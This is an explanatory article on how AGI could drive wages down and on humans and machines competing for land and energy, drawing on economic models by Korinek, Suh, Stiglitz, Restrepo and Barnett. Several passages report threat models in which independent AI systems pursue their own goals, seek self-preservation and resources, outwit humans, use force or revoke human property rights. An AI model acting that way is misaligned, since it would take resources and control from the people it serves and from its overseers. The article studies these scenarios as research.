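# Competitive and Graceful Replacement of Humans by Machines

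## What replacement, competition and a graceful handover mean

The replacement of humans by machines, in the broad sense, is a possible transition in which AI systems and robots come to do nearly everything people now do, from paid work to managing and governing. Economists, evolutionary theorists and AI researchers have modelled parts of this transition, but it has not happened yet. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and over two centuries average wages rose and mass unemployment did not become permanent. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this pattern may not hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, including tasks that do not exist yet.

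Suppose that a machine can do a bookkeeper's job for three dollars a day. An employer who looks only at cost will not pay her more than that for the same work. She can keep the job by accepting that wage, but it won't buy her a healthy diet. The World Bank (2026) put the average cost of such a diet in 2025 at 4.28 dollars a day per person, in dollars adjusted for local prices, though bare survival costs less. The number of jobs is therefore a poor measure of how well workers can live, because, as Barnett points out, a job always exists for someone who will take a low enough wage.

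Her wage alone does not decide what happens to her, because she may own shares, draw a state pension or live on charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also earn income from investments. They published it on the blog of their own company, Mechanize, which works on automating labour, so they have a stake in an optimistic forecast. The distinction between wages and income still holds. Whether she gets any of that other income depends on who owns what, and on who can take it away.

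### Work, decisions and population

The bookkeeper's case is replacement in work, in which a machine performs a task that a person would otherwise do for pay. In replacement in decisions, a machine makes a decision that people used to make. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gave the screening of applicants for schools, jobs and loans as an example that already existed. Replacement in population means that machines multiply while the number of humans falls.

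Any of these can happen without the others. Machines could take over all the dockers' work at a port, and the dockers could retire on full pensions, while a human board and the voters who regulate it kept deciding which ships the port serves. The human population would not have to fall either. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models an economy in which machine labour substitutes perfectly for human labour. If the machines are productive enough, and humans keep the income from land and other scarce resources, that economy supports more people than it could without machines.

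Decisions can pass to machines while everyone keeps a job. A loan officer may keep her job and salary after software starts choosing the borrowers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push firms in this direction, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers. The title refers to humans losing influence through many small replacements of their labour and judgement, without a violent takeover.

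Population replacement is the least familiar kind. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat humans and AI systems as two interacting populations. In their model, human population growth depends on how much AI activity benefits or harms people and on how many AI systems there are relative to people. The human population could shrink even while people keep working and voting. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, observe that it could also shrink without famine, if a growing number of people decide they cannot afford the space and education they want for their children. In that case, competition for resources does link the three kinds of replacement, because falling wages and expensive land lead to smaller families.

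### What sets the wage, and what sets the floor

The three-dollar ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay follows from a standard result. In a competitive market the wage tends towards the worker's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, as the research organisation published Barnett's essay, works this out with a textbook production function:

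$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour and K capital such as buildings and tools. The exponents a and b lie between zero and one. The marginal product of labour is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

$$w = a A L^{a-1} K^b$$

Because a is less than one, the wage w falls as L grows. Every machine that fully substitutes for a worker adds to L. If a is 0.6 and technology and capital stay fixed, a tenfold increase in labour lowers the wage by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, and a and b sum to one, the wage does not fall.

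The fall in the wage returns once production needs a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can expand by investing. Land is the usual example. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and the three exponents sum to one, multiplying labour and capital by ten lowers the wage by about a fifth. Better technology (a higher A) raises the wage, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger and for how long. "Fixed" is also a matter of degree. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1 per cent of what the Earth receives from the sun, so energy is scarce today mostly because the equipment to collect it is scarce.

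*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar ceiling on wages in an economy with AGI. As computing resources expand, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, meaning what those resources could earn in their best other use. That may be well above the machine's electricity bill while computing power is scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can survive even as the automated share of tasks approaches one, provided that machines make the remaining human work productive enough, or capital grows enough, to offset the shrinking list of human tasks.

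The old view was that wages could not stay below subsistence, the resources that a human or a machine needs to maintain and replace itself. Korinek models both populations as growing by a factor G(x), where x is the resources each member absorbs. Subsistence is the x at which G(x) equals one, so that the population neither grows nor shrinks. The resources include food, housing and the cost of raising children for humans, and energy, hardware and repairs for machines.

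In an economy of humans alone, a wage below subsistence cannot last. Workers die or have too few children to replace themselves, labour becomes scarce, and the wage recovers. Machines that fully substitute for people prevent this recovery by keeping labour plentiful as the human population shrinks. The wage can then settle at the machine's subsistence level, which Epoch AI suggests would be lower than the human one. Humans tire and have limited memory and concentration, so even a machine no more energy-efficient than the human body could produce more from the same energy.

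### Absolute and relative loss

A fall in wages is different from a loss to humanity, which can be absolute or relative. An absolute loss leaves humans with less than they had before, in living standards, security or numbers. A relative loss leaves them with a smaller share of wealth or power, even if they have more in total. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence, and "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy.

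Korinek and Stiglitz describe a case in which workers lose only in relative terms. If capital keeps pace with machine labour, human wages stay the same while labour's share of total income goes to zero. They add that this would not be too bad for workers, assuming they care only about their absolute income.

Relative loss can do material harm, though, as well as hurt pride. Imagine an economy that grows a hundredfold while the human share of its income falls from 100 to 5 per cent. Humans can now buy five times as many manufactured goods. But the supply of land is fixed, and how much of any fixed supply they can buy depends on their share of income. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that in housing, competition for land can leave workers worse off even when their wages still buy as many products.

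### Owned and independent AI systems

It also matters whether the AI system on the other side of that bidding is owned or independent. An owned system works at the direction of a person or human organisation, which collects the earnings. An independent system pursues goals its users did not set and spends the resources it controls on them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the second kind as systems that "can independently pursue high-level goals" by making and carrying out long-term plans.

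If someone owns the machine that undercuts a bookkeeper, she is really competing with its owner. That conflict is between people, and ordinary tax law can address it. An independent system, however, may try to acquire land and electricity for its own use.

Legal ownership does not always show which kind of replacement is taking place. At one end of Korinek's model, machines receive just their subsistence and humans take all the income from fixed factors. Korinek says this could mean that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke"; resources flow the same way in either case. Conversely, legal owners may control very little. Korinek compares advanced AI to large technology corporations, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. He and Stiglitz doubt that human ownership could survive a wide enough gap in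 intelligence, and compare it to a two-year-old trying to exert property rights over adults.

### Competitive and graceful replacement

In a competitive replacement, machines displace humans by outbidding, outgrowing or overpowering them, whether or not anyone intends it. In a graceful replacement, humans give up roles by choice and keep a secure, adequate life afterwards. Neither term is established in economics or AI research, and the two do not cover every case. For example, a country that voted to hand its farms to machines and then went hungry would fit neither definition.

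One source of the word is the roboticist Hans Moravec. Ahead of a book due in early 1994, he told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that taxes on robot-run industries could pay for a retirement age that fell step by step to birth. "The trick is to handle this retirement gracefully," he said. He was answering a question about a pension plan, and a pension secures an income for as long as someone pays it. A graceful handover has to pass four tests:

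1. Humans agree to it.
2. They suffer no absolute loss.
3. They stay secure after they have lost their bargaining power.
4. They keep some say.

People have agreed to a handover, in a useful sense, only if they could have refused it together without ruining themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will lose their place to those who don't. Every firm in such an economy signs its contracts freely, but nobody has chosen the overall result, so the contracts alone don't establish agreement.

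The second test needs a baseline, and an average is not enough. Korinek and Stiglitz use the Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They show that labour-replacing technology can meet this standard if governments tax the windfall gains and compensate the losers, but markets alone do not guarantee it. The standard is too weak for the poor. According to World Bank figures, about 2.7 billion people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, and a transition that left them no better off would pass the test without giving them an adequate life. A population that shrinks because parents find children too expensive fails the test, even though each couple made its own decision.

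Security is probably the most demanding of the four. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance did much to make institutions serve ordinary people. Even cruel regimes needed people, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Machines that work and fight remove this limit on how badly a state can treat its citizens. Payments to humans would then have to continue for some reason other than their usefulness, and economic models tend to assume that they will. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that their proposals for protecting humans work only if superintelligent AI does not revoke the property rights involved.

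People could hold a small minority of the world's power and still meet the requirement of keeping some say, provided that they could change the terms of their own support and refuse changes to their own lives.

Suppose people have voted in a referendum to hand industry and government to AI systems. Every adult now receives five times the old average income, and elections have lapsed because nobody saw a use for them. This humanity passes the first test because it agreed to the handover, and it passes the material part of the second because its living standards rose. It fails the other two because it has no say and its only security is a thirty-year record of punctual payments. If the payments stopped, no strike or vote could bring them back.

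Humanity could instead be poor but sovereign. In this case, humans sit in every parliament and command every army. AI-run firms do the work and have lawfully bought much of the farmland, wages no longer cover food, and the average family lives on half of what it used to have. Voters could tax the firms, but each country fears that the firms would move to a neighboring one. This humanity clearly fails the second test, and it is doubtful that it passes the first, since no country could have refused alone. It passes the fourth. It does better on the third than the rich humanity, because courts and armies still answer to people, and a tax that several countries adopted together could repair much of the damage. That advantage may not last. Hungry people sell their property sooner, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell land and other scarce holdings to AI systems that can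 pay more for them.

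## Whether people can keep earning once machines can do their work

People who can live on their wages don't have to sell their land to AI systems or to anyone else. The most common reason for expecting wages to hold up is comparative advantage, a principle of trade theory that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. It explains why a rich country that makes everything more efficiently than a poor one still gains by buying some of the poor country's goods. Applied to machines, the argument has four steps:

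1. A machine that spends an hour on one job cannot spend that hour on another, so every job it does has an opportunity cost.
2. Machines may be better than people at everything, but their lead is larger in some jobs than in others.
3. In the jobs where that lead is smallest, people give up less than machines do by taking the work.
4. If people specialise in those jobs and trade with whoever runs the machines, both sides end up with more than they could produce alone.

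### A worked example

Say the bookkeeper can prepare two sets of accounts or repair four bicycles in a day, and a machine can prepare 100 sets or repair 20 bicycles. To repair one bicycle, the machine gives up five sets of accounts, while she gives up half a set.

A worker and a machine's owner can both gain from trade even if the machine is better than she is at both repairs and accounts. If she works alone and splits her day evenly, she completes two repairs and one set of accounts. If she spends the whole day on repairs and trades two of them for two sets of accounts each, she ends up with two repairs and four sets of accounts. The owner gives her four sets of accounts for the two repairs, whereas using the machine for those repairs would have meant completing ten fewer sets.

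So she always has something to sell, but the argument sets no minimum on her pay. The ratios only determine who does which job. Her earnings also depend on the cost of running one more machine. If firms can add as many machines as they like at 100 dollars a day each, competition brings the price of a repair down to five dollars and she earns 20 dollars a day. If a machine costs 15 dollars a day, she earns three dollars a day, even though her comparative advantage in bicycle repair hasn't changed.

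She isn't necessarily poorer on three dollars a day, because accounts have become cheaper too. Her four repairs still buy twenty sets of accounts. She is worse off only if she needs something whose price hasn't fallen along with the cost of machines. Food is the most likely example, since growing it takes land that the machines' owners may want for something else. If her food still costs four dollars a day, she can no longer afford it on her wage.

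Cheap copying also weakens the first step of the argument. A surgeon who does her own typing loses time in the operating theatre, because there is only one of her. Someone who needs a software worker in two places can start a second copy, and the opportunity cost is only the extra hardware and electricity. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory does not even guarantee that any occupation will be left to people alone. In the textbook case of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. The other, if it is large enough, makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be in the position of that larger country.

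The principle is also limited because it guarantees only that people do better by trading than by working alone. That means a good deal to a farmer with her own fields, but a bookkeeper who rents her flat and owns no tools produces close to nothing alone, so almost any wage would count as a gain for her.

### The race between automation and capital

Comparative advantage does not determine whether wages rise or fall. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that this depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

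They break work down into tasks far smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching a class, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the students' faces. Tasks differ in complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do all the tasks, but at any moment machines can do only those below a frontier of complexity. This frontier moves outwards exponentially, as computing power has.

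The tasks complement one another, so more of one is of limited use without more of the rest. This is why people can earn so much while machines do most of the work: the economy needs the remaining tasks, and only people can supply them. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital and L the supply of labour, with K and L in units that do the same amount of work on an automated task. Each automated task then gets K/Φ of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) of labour. Labour earns more than capital as long as it is the scarcer of the two, that is, as long as

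$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

When capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them go back to tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

As automation advances, it raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the remaining human tasks, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later, so with a fixed capital stock wages rise and then fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks complement each other strongly, total wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks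 and then drop by about 85 per cent.

But automation also raises the return on investment, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines will always be unable to do some of them, and what happens to wages depends on how fast that share shrinks. Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the values used in their simulations, give two thresholds. When the share shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow forever, but more slowly as automation speeds up. Above 18 per cent, capital cannot grow fast enough, and wages collapse even though some tasks always remain for people.

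The brain has finite computing capacity, so human tasks plausibly have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines will eventually be able to do all of them, and no amount of saving will prevent wages from collapsing.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. They base the timing of the two AGI cases on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
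|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, then slow progress through a long tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

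Output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 per cent in the AGI cases. "Collapse" means that the wage falls to the return on an equal amount of capital, which is about 64 per cent below the initial wage on the paper's starting values. The model has no subsistence level, so it cannot show whether people could live on that wage. It also has a single representative household, which owns all the capital and grows richer while its wages fall. Most real households own little capital and would have little income from it to offset the fall in wages.

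Wages can also diverge in ways an average doesn't show. In a model by Korinek and Suh, workers differ in the most complex task they can perform. If some people's skills have no upper limit, an ever smaller group earns ever higher wages while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's wage.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. The first gives a fixed factor, such as minerals, a 10 per cent share of production. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The second automates research as well as production, and technology improves so fast that wages rise rapidly along with output, even after machines have taken over every task. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to operate, with fixed factors eventually setting the limit, but they do not model the two together, which is probably the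 case that matters most.

### Why Restrepo expects total wages to rise

Restrepo, who sits on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without limiting growth. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. As computing resources expand, machines take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

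When all work is of the bottleneck kind, output approaches

$$Y = p\,(Q + H)$$

where Q is the stock of computing resources, H is the amount of computing that it would take to reproduce all human work, and p is the output that one unit of computing yields. A person's wage is p times the computing that her work saves. That amount does not grow, so the wage levels off while Q and the economy go on growing. Labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), goes to zero. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, all of today's computers about 10<sup>21</sup>, and the computers of the far future perhaps 10<sup>54</sup>. The last figure is very speculative, but the share would be tiny at a small fraction of it.

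He nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing there just as people used to. If they could make more in the zone than they earned outside it, then in a competitive economy they would already have moved there. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

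But the zone needs land, energy and minerals, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails for wages once such inputs are scarce. He replies that AGI would help to expand their supply, and that the combined income from labour and scarce resources would rise in any case, since people own those resources too. But people who own none of these resources and live on their wages could still lose.

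The other difficulty is that Restrepo's proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all. Korinek and Suh's model gives nearly the same result, because its wage under full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. They call this a collapse because workers today earn far more, thanks to the machines that already complement them. The two papers disagree much less about where wages end up than about what to compare them with. The right comparison for deciding whether people suffer an absolute loss is with what they have now.

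Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also make this objection in *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the economy starts from today's partial automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product.

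Earnings also depend on whether automation arrives gradually or suddenly. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the constraint, machines take over gradually and total wages rise as they do, though some groups do badly for a time. If computing is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each breakthrough at once, and workers who lose the last task their skills were good for take a sudden pay cut. However, automation that is already feasible can take a long time to become cheap. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks machines could already do.

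### The odds of a wage below subsistence

In the essay that Epoch AI published in January 2025, Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and about 2 in 3 within 100 years. Neither model includes a probability for this.

The two forecasts rest on different kinds of scarcity. Over 20 years, the danger is that AI workers will multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways that make labour productive. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge project. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

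Over the longer period he assumes that invention runs out. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must therefore slow down at some point. From then on, the fixed supply of land and energy pulls wages down, as it did in the farming economies before the Industrial Revolution. (Korinek and Stiglitz model the competition for such resources in detail.)

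The arithmetic shows convincingly that wages can't stay ahead of scarcity forever, but it doesn't show that the limit arrives within a century, a much shorter time than 30,000 years. Barnett describes his 2 in 3 estimate about the timing as a guess. It already allows for regulations that protect human workers from competition and for customers who prefer to deal with a person.

### The comparison with horses

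Horses and mules are a precedent for workers whose wages fell below subsistence. American farms had roughly 25 million of them in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Comparative advantage applied to them as much as it does to people, so there was always some work worth giving them. But once a tractor did the work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, farmers stopped breeding replacements.

The comparison with horses explains wages better than people like to think. The usual objection is that horses could do only a few things, while people whose jobs disappear can learn new ones. That objection holds for every machine so far, but AGI in Barnett's sense can do the new jobs too, so being able to learn them no longer protects anyone's wages.

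The comparison between horses and people holds only for wages. Horses owned no pasture or shares in tractor companies, so all the gains from replacing them went to others. People own land and capital, and can live on the income while those holdings last. Unlike horses, people who lose their jobs can also elect a government that taxes the machines' owners, and people can decide how many children to have. These advantages are spread very unevenly. Someone with no savings in a country with a weak state is much closer to the horse's position than a shareholder in Norway is.

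### Work that people want a person to do

People may be able to keep earning wages if customers want a person to do some work even when a machine could do it. Many of the horses alive today are similarly kept for riding and racing. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, if there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after machines can do everything.

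They also give reasons why such jobs might not last. If AI judges turned out to be much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting a biased human decide a defendant's case. Robots might also imitate people so well that customers could no longer tell the difference.

Restrepo treats the human touch as a quality that enough computing can make up for. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. On this assumption, the cost of computing limits pay even in jobs that people still do. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace him, the restaurant would replace him.

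The ceiling does not apply where customers are paying for the person rather than just a result. Thompson and colleagues use the example of athletes. People watch a sprint to see what a human body can do, so a faster machine is no substitute. Patients mostly want to be cured and would probably switch to a machine, but sports fans and people at a funeral mostly want a person to be there.

How much work this would support depends on what people spend. If the economy grows tenfold while the share of income spent on human work falls from 50 to 5 per cent, total wages stay the same. That much demand doesn't seem impossible. How the wages would be distributed is more worrying, because millions can watch the same athlete, and the money would then go to very few people. Care, teaching and hospitality would spread it more widely, since each worker can serve only a limited number of people, but many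 customers might settle for a machine in those jobs.

### What employment data show in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general loss of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could do.

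Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is thus 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. The number they let go has changed little, and base pay has barely changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work.

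Economists still disagree about whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed the first version of these findings, from August 2025, to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect than data from ADP's clients. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. But the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers'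 hiring in the United States and Britain.

The newest study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), finds no such effect on unemployment. It uses a national household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. The study did find some link between occupations that allow remote work and higher unemployment.

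Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes a shop job instead is missing from the payroll records for exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed. She would still have suffered a loss, as workers did in many earlier waves of automation.

Data of this kind provide very little evidence about full automation. They cover a period in which machines can do some tasks and people can move to others. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise during this stage even if they later collapse. Wages still grow slightly in the early years of their baseline AGI scenario, so we would expect a healthy labour market now under either that scenario or business as usual.

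## Competition for land and energy: the Malthusian model

In Korinek and Suh's model, one household owns everything, so it makes no difference who collects the income from scarce land or minerals. Korinek and Stiglitz mainly ask who collects that income. They begin with an economy in which people own the machines and end with one in which independent AI systems bid against humans for land and energy. They admit that the second part is speculative and requires "a certain suspension of disbelief."

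### How machines shift income towards capital and land

In their basic model, an economy produces output Y from capital K and labour, and labour is simply the sum of human labour H and machine labour M:

$$Y = F(K, H + M)$$

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. For any function with this property, if each unit of labour and capital earns its marginal product, the payments add up to exactly the whole output:

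$$(H+M)F_L + K F_K = F$$

Here F<sub>L</sub>, the marginal product of labour, is the wage, and F<sub>K</sub> is the return on a unit of capital. To find the effect of one more machine, Korinek and Stiglitz differentiate both sides with respect to M. The term F<sub>L</sub> then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$(H+M)F_{LL} + K F_{KL} = 0$$

The first term is what the existing workers and machines lose because the wage falls. The second is what the owners of capital gain because their capital has more labour to work with. The two cancel exactly. The new machine also adds its marginal product to output, and the machine's owner receives that product.

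Suppose that output is the square root of K times L, where K is capital and L is all labour, and that 100 workers use 100 units of capital. The workers earn 50 in total, and so do the owners of capital. Machines that do the work of 44 people then raise output to 120, of which the workers earn 41.7, the owners of capital 60 and the owners of the machines 18.3. Capital's gain of 10 exceeds the workers' loss of 8.3, whereas the two would cancel for a very small change. A government could tax part of that gain to compensate the workers and leave nobody worse off. In practice it would have to distinguish old capital from new, since taxing new capital discourages investment.

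Over a longer period, the high return on capital attracts more capital. If firms can manufacture every input, including labour, the economy can grow exponentially through capital accumulation alone, even without new technology, and wages need not fall. If one factor is fixed, however, it eventually limits growth and lowers wages, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's model its owners receive all the gains. In the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek compares this with the time before industrialisation, when labour was not particularly valuable because population growth could supply more of it.

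Landowners' gains are easier to tax than those of other investors, because nobody can respond to the tax by making less land.

Fixed land does not have to stop growth altogether. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income rises, and inventors have increasing reason to find ways to use less of it, such as higher crop yields or taller buildings. In the long run, the economy grows as fast as this land-saving technology improves.

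### From early gains to unaffordable land

In the analysis so far, people own the land, the capital and the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz then consider what happens if humans cannot or do not assert ownership over AI systems. They draw on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, improve itself and accumulate resources, because doing so helps it achieve that goal.

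Humans and such systems would be in a Malthusian race, in which populations grow as far as their resources allow and the more efficient one takes a rising share of those resources. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps most people near subsistence. Advanced countries escaped this over the next two centuries because production grew faster than population and people chose to have fewer children.

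Humans are at a disadvantage in this competition both as workers and in how they reproduce. Raising a child takes food, housing and years of care, and human biology changes slowly. Computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, according to the broad version of Moore's law that Korinek and Stiglitz use. At that rate it increases about a thousandfold in 20 years, about the time it takes to raise one adult.

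At first this would look like an economic boom. People without useful skills lose income, but humanity as a whole gains from trading with very productive AI systems. Most of the scarce resources these systems need, such as silicon, are of little interest to humans, so the systems' demand puts only modest pressure on the prices people pay. Anyone who owns something that helps improve AI, such as programming skills or intellectual property, does very well.

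Later, as AI systems multiply, they compete for land and energy too. Land and energy become unaffordable for people who live on wages or a fixed income, and these people cut back. Eventually their real income is so low that their numbers fall.

The human population could shrink without anyone starving if people had smaller families. If couples have 1.4 children on average, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is a third smaller than the last. After three generations, fewer than a third of the people remain. Birth rates in most rich countries are already below replacement for reasons that have little to do with AI, so it would be hard to tell when competition with machines had started to lower them.

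Korinek suggested in 2018 that the race may already be happening, and cited the rising wages of programmers and the rising price of land in Silicon Valley. This is weak evidence, because any successful industry bids up the wages of its specialists, and restrictions on building would make land in Silicon Valley expensive whatever industry was based there.

### Two populations on the same land

The formal version treats humans and machines alike, as populations that absorb resources and supply labour. In his presentation *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek gives each its own growth function:

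$$L_h' = G_h(x_h)\,L_h \qquad\qquad L_m' = G_m(x_m)\,L_m$$

L is the size of a population now and L′ is its size in the next period, with h for humans and m for machines. As before, x is the amount each member absorbs, and subsistence, now written s, is the value of x at which G equals one. The model can describe machines even if they aren't conscious and don't want anything.

In the simplest case there is one good, and it takes land and labour to produce:

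$$Y = T^{a}(A_hL_h + A_mL_m)^{1-a}$$

T is the fixed factor, here land, and a is its share of income. A<sub>h</sub> and A<sub>m</sub> are the amounts of work that one human and one machine do. The populations are stable when their combined upkeep uses up all the output, so that

$$s_hL_h + s_mL_m = Y$$

Many pairs of populations satisfy this equation. At one end is the human maximum, the largest stable number of humans that the economy can support. Machines are worth having at this maximum only if

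$$(1-a)\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}$$

The ratio A/s is the work that a human or a machine does per unit of upkeep. A machine produces more than it uses, leaving a surplus that can support additional people, only if its ratio is sufficiently higher than a human's. This is because an extra machine has to work on the same land as everyone else and therefore adds less than the average. If half of all income goes to land, the machine's ratio must be more than twice the human's. Below that threshold, maintaining machines reduces the number of people the land can support.

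The other end is the machine maximum, where there are no humans. Such an economy would not collapse for lack of human customers, because demand comes from whoever has income, and an economy can spend its whole output on chips, electricity and repairs as easily as on food and holidays. Korinek rightly calls the common objection that it would collapse a fallacy.

Where an economy ends up between these two points depends on who controls its resources. In the version of the model he presented in September 2018, Korinek lists several ways AI systems could gain control of more of them. They might legally own some property from the start, or accumulate it because they are more productive and more patient than people. Outside the market, they could outwit humans or use force. Computer viruses, for example, already take over hardware without the owner's permission.

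### What happens when humans own less of the land

Korinek gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to make the arithmetic easy. The value of a is one half, there is one unit of land, and each human and each machine needs one unit of output to subsist. A human does one unit of work and a machine does eight.

Without machines, output is the square root of the human population. Each person needs one unit of output, so output must equal the population, which means the population is 1. Each person earns 0.5 in wages and 0.5 from land.

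If machines are added but humans keep all the land, machines multiply until one more produces just enough to cover its upkeep of one. If N is the total work done, measured in units of human work, a machine's marginal product is 4/√N, which equals one when N is 16. Output, the square root of N, is then 4. A human does an eighth of a machine's work, so the human wage is 0.125, far below subsistence. But humans also receive all the income from land, which is half of output, or 2. Their total income is therefore 2 plus an eighth of their number. For everyone to subsist, this must equal their number, which gives a human population of 16/7, or about 2.29.

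If humans own only a fraction θ of the land, and AI systems own the rest and spend the income on their own upkeep and growth, two equations determine both populations:

$$L_h = \frac{\theta\sqrt{N}}{2} + \frac{L_h}{2\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad L_h + L_m = \sqrt{N}$$

In the first, the human population equals its income from land plus its wages. In the second, the upkeep of both populations equals output.

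| Land in human hands | Humans | Machines | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without machines | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| All | 2.29 | 1.71 | 0.125 |
| Half | 1.66 | 4.43 | 0.082 |
| About 27 per cent | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.071 |
| A tenth | 0.41 | 7.22 | 0.066 |
| None | 0 | 8.00 | 0.063 |

The wage is below subsistence in every row with machines, yet the human population ranges from more than twice its old size to zero, depending on how much land humans own. Humans who own all the land do well because they also have income from it, but those without land cannot live on the wage, however hard they work. If humans own about 27 per cent of the land, their population stays at its old size, though they have still suffered a large relative loss.

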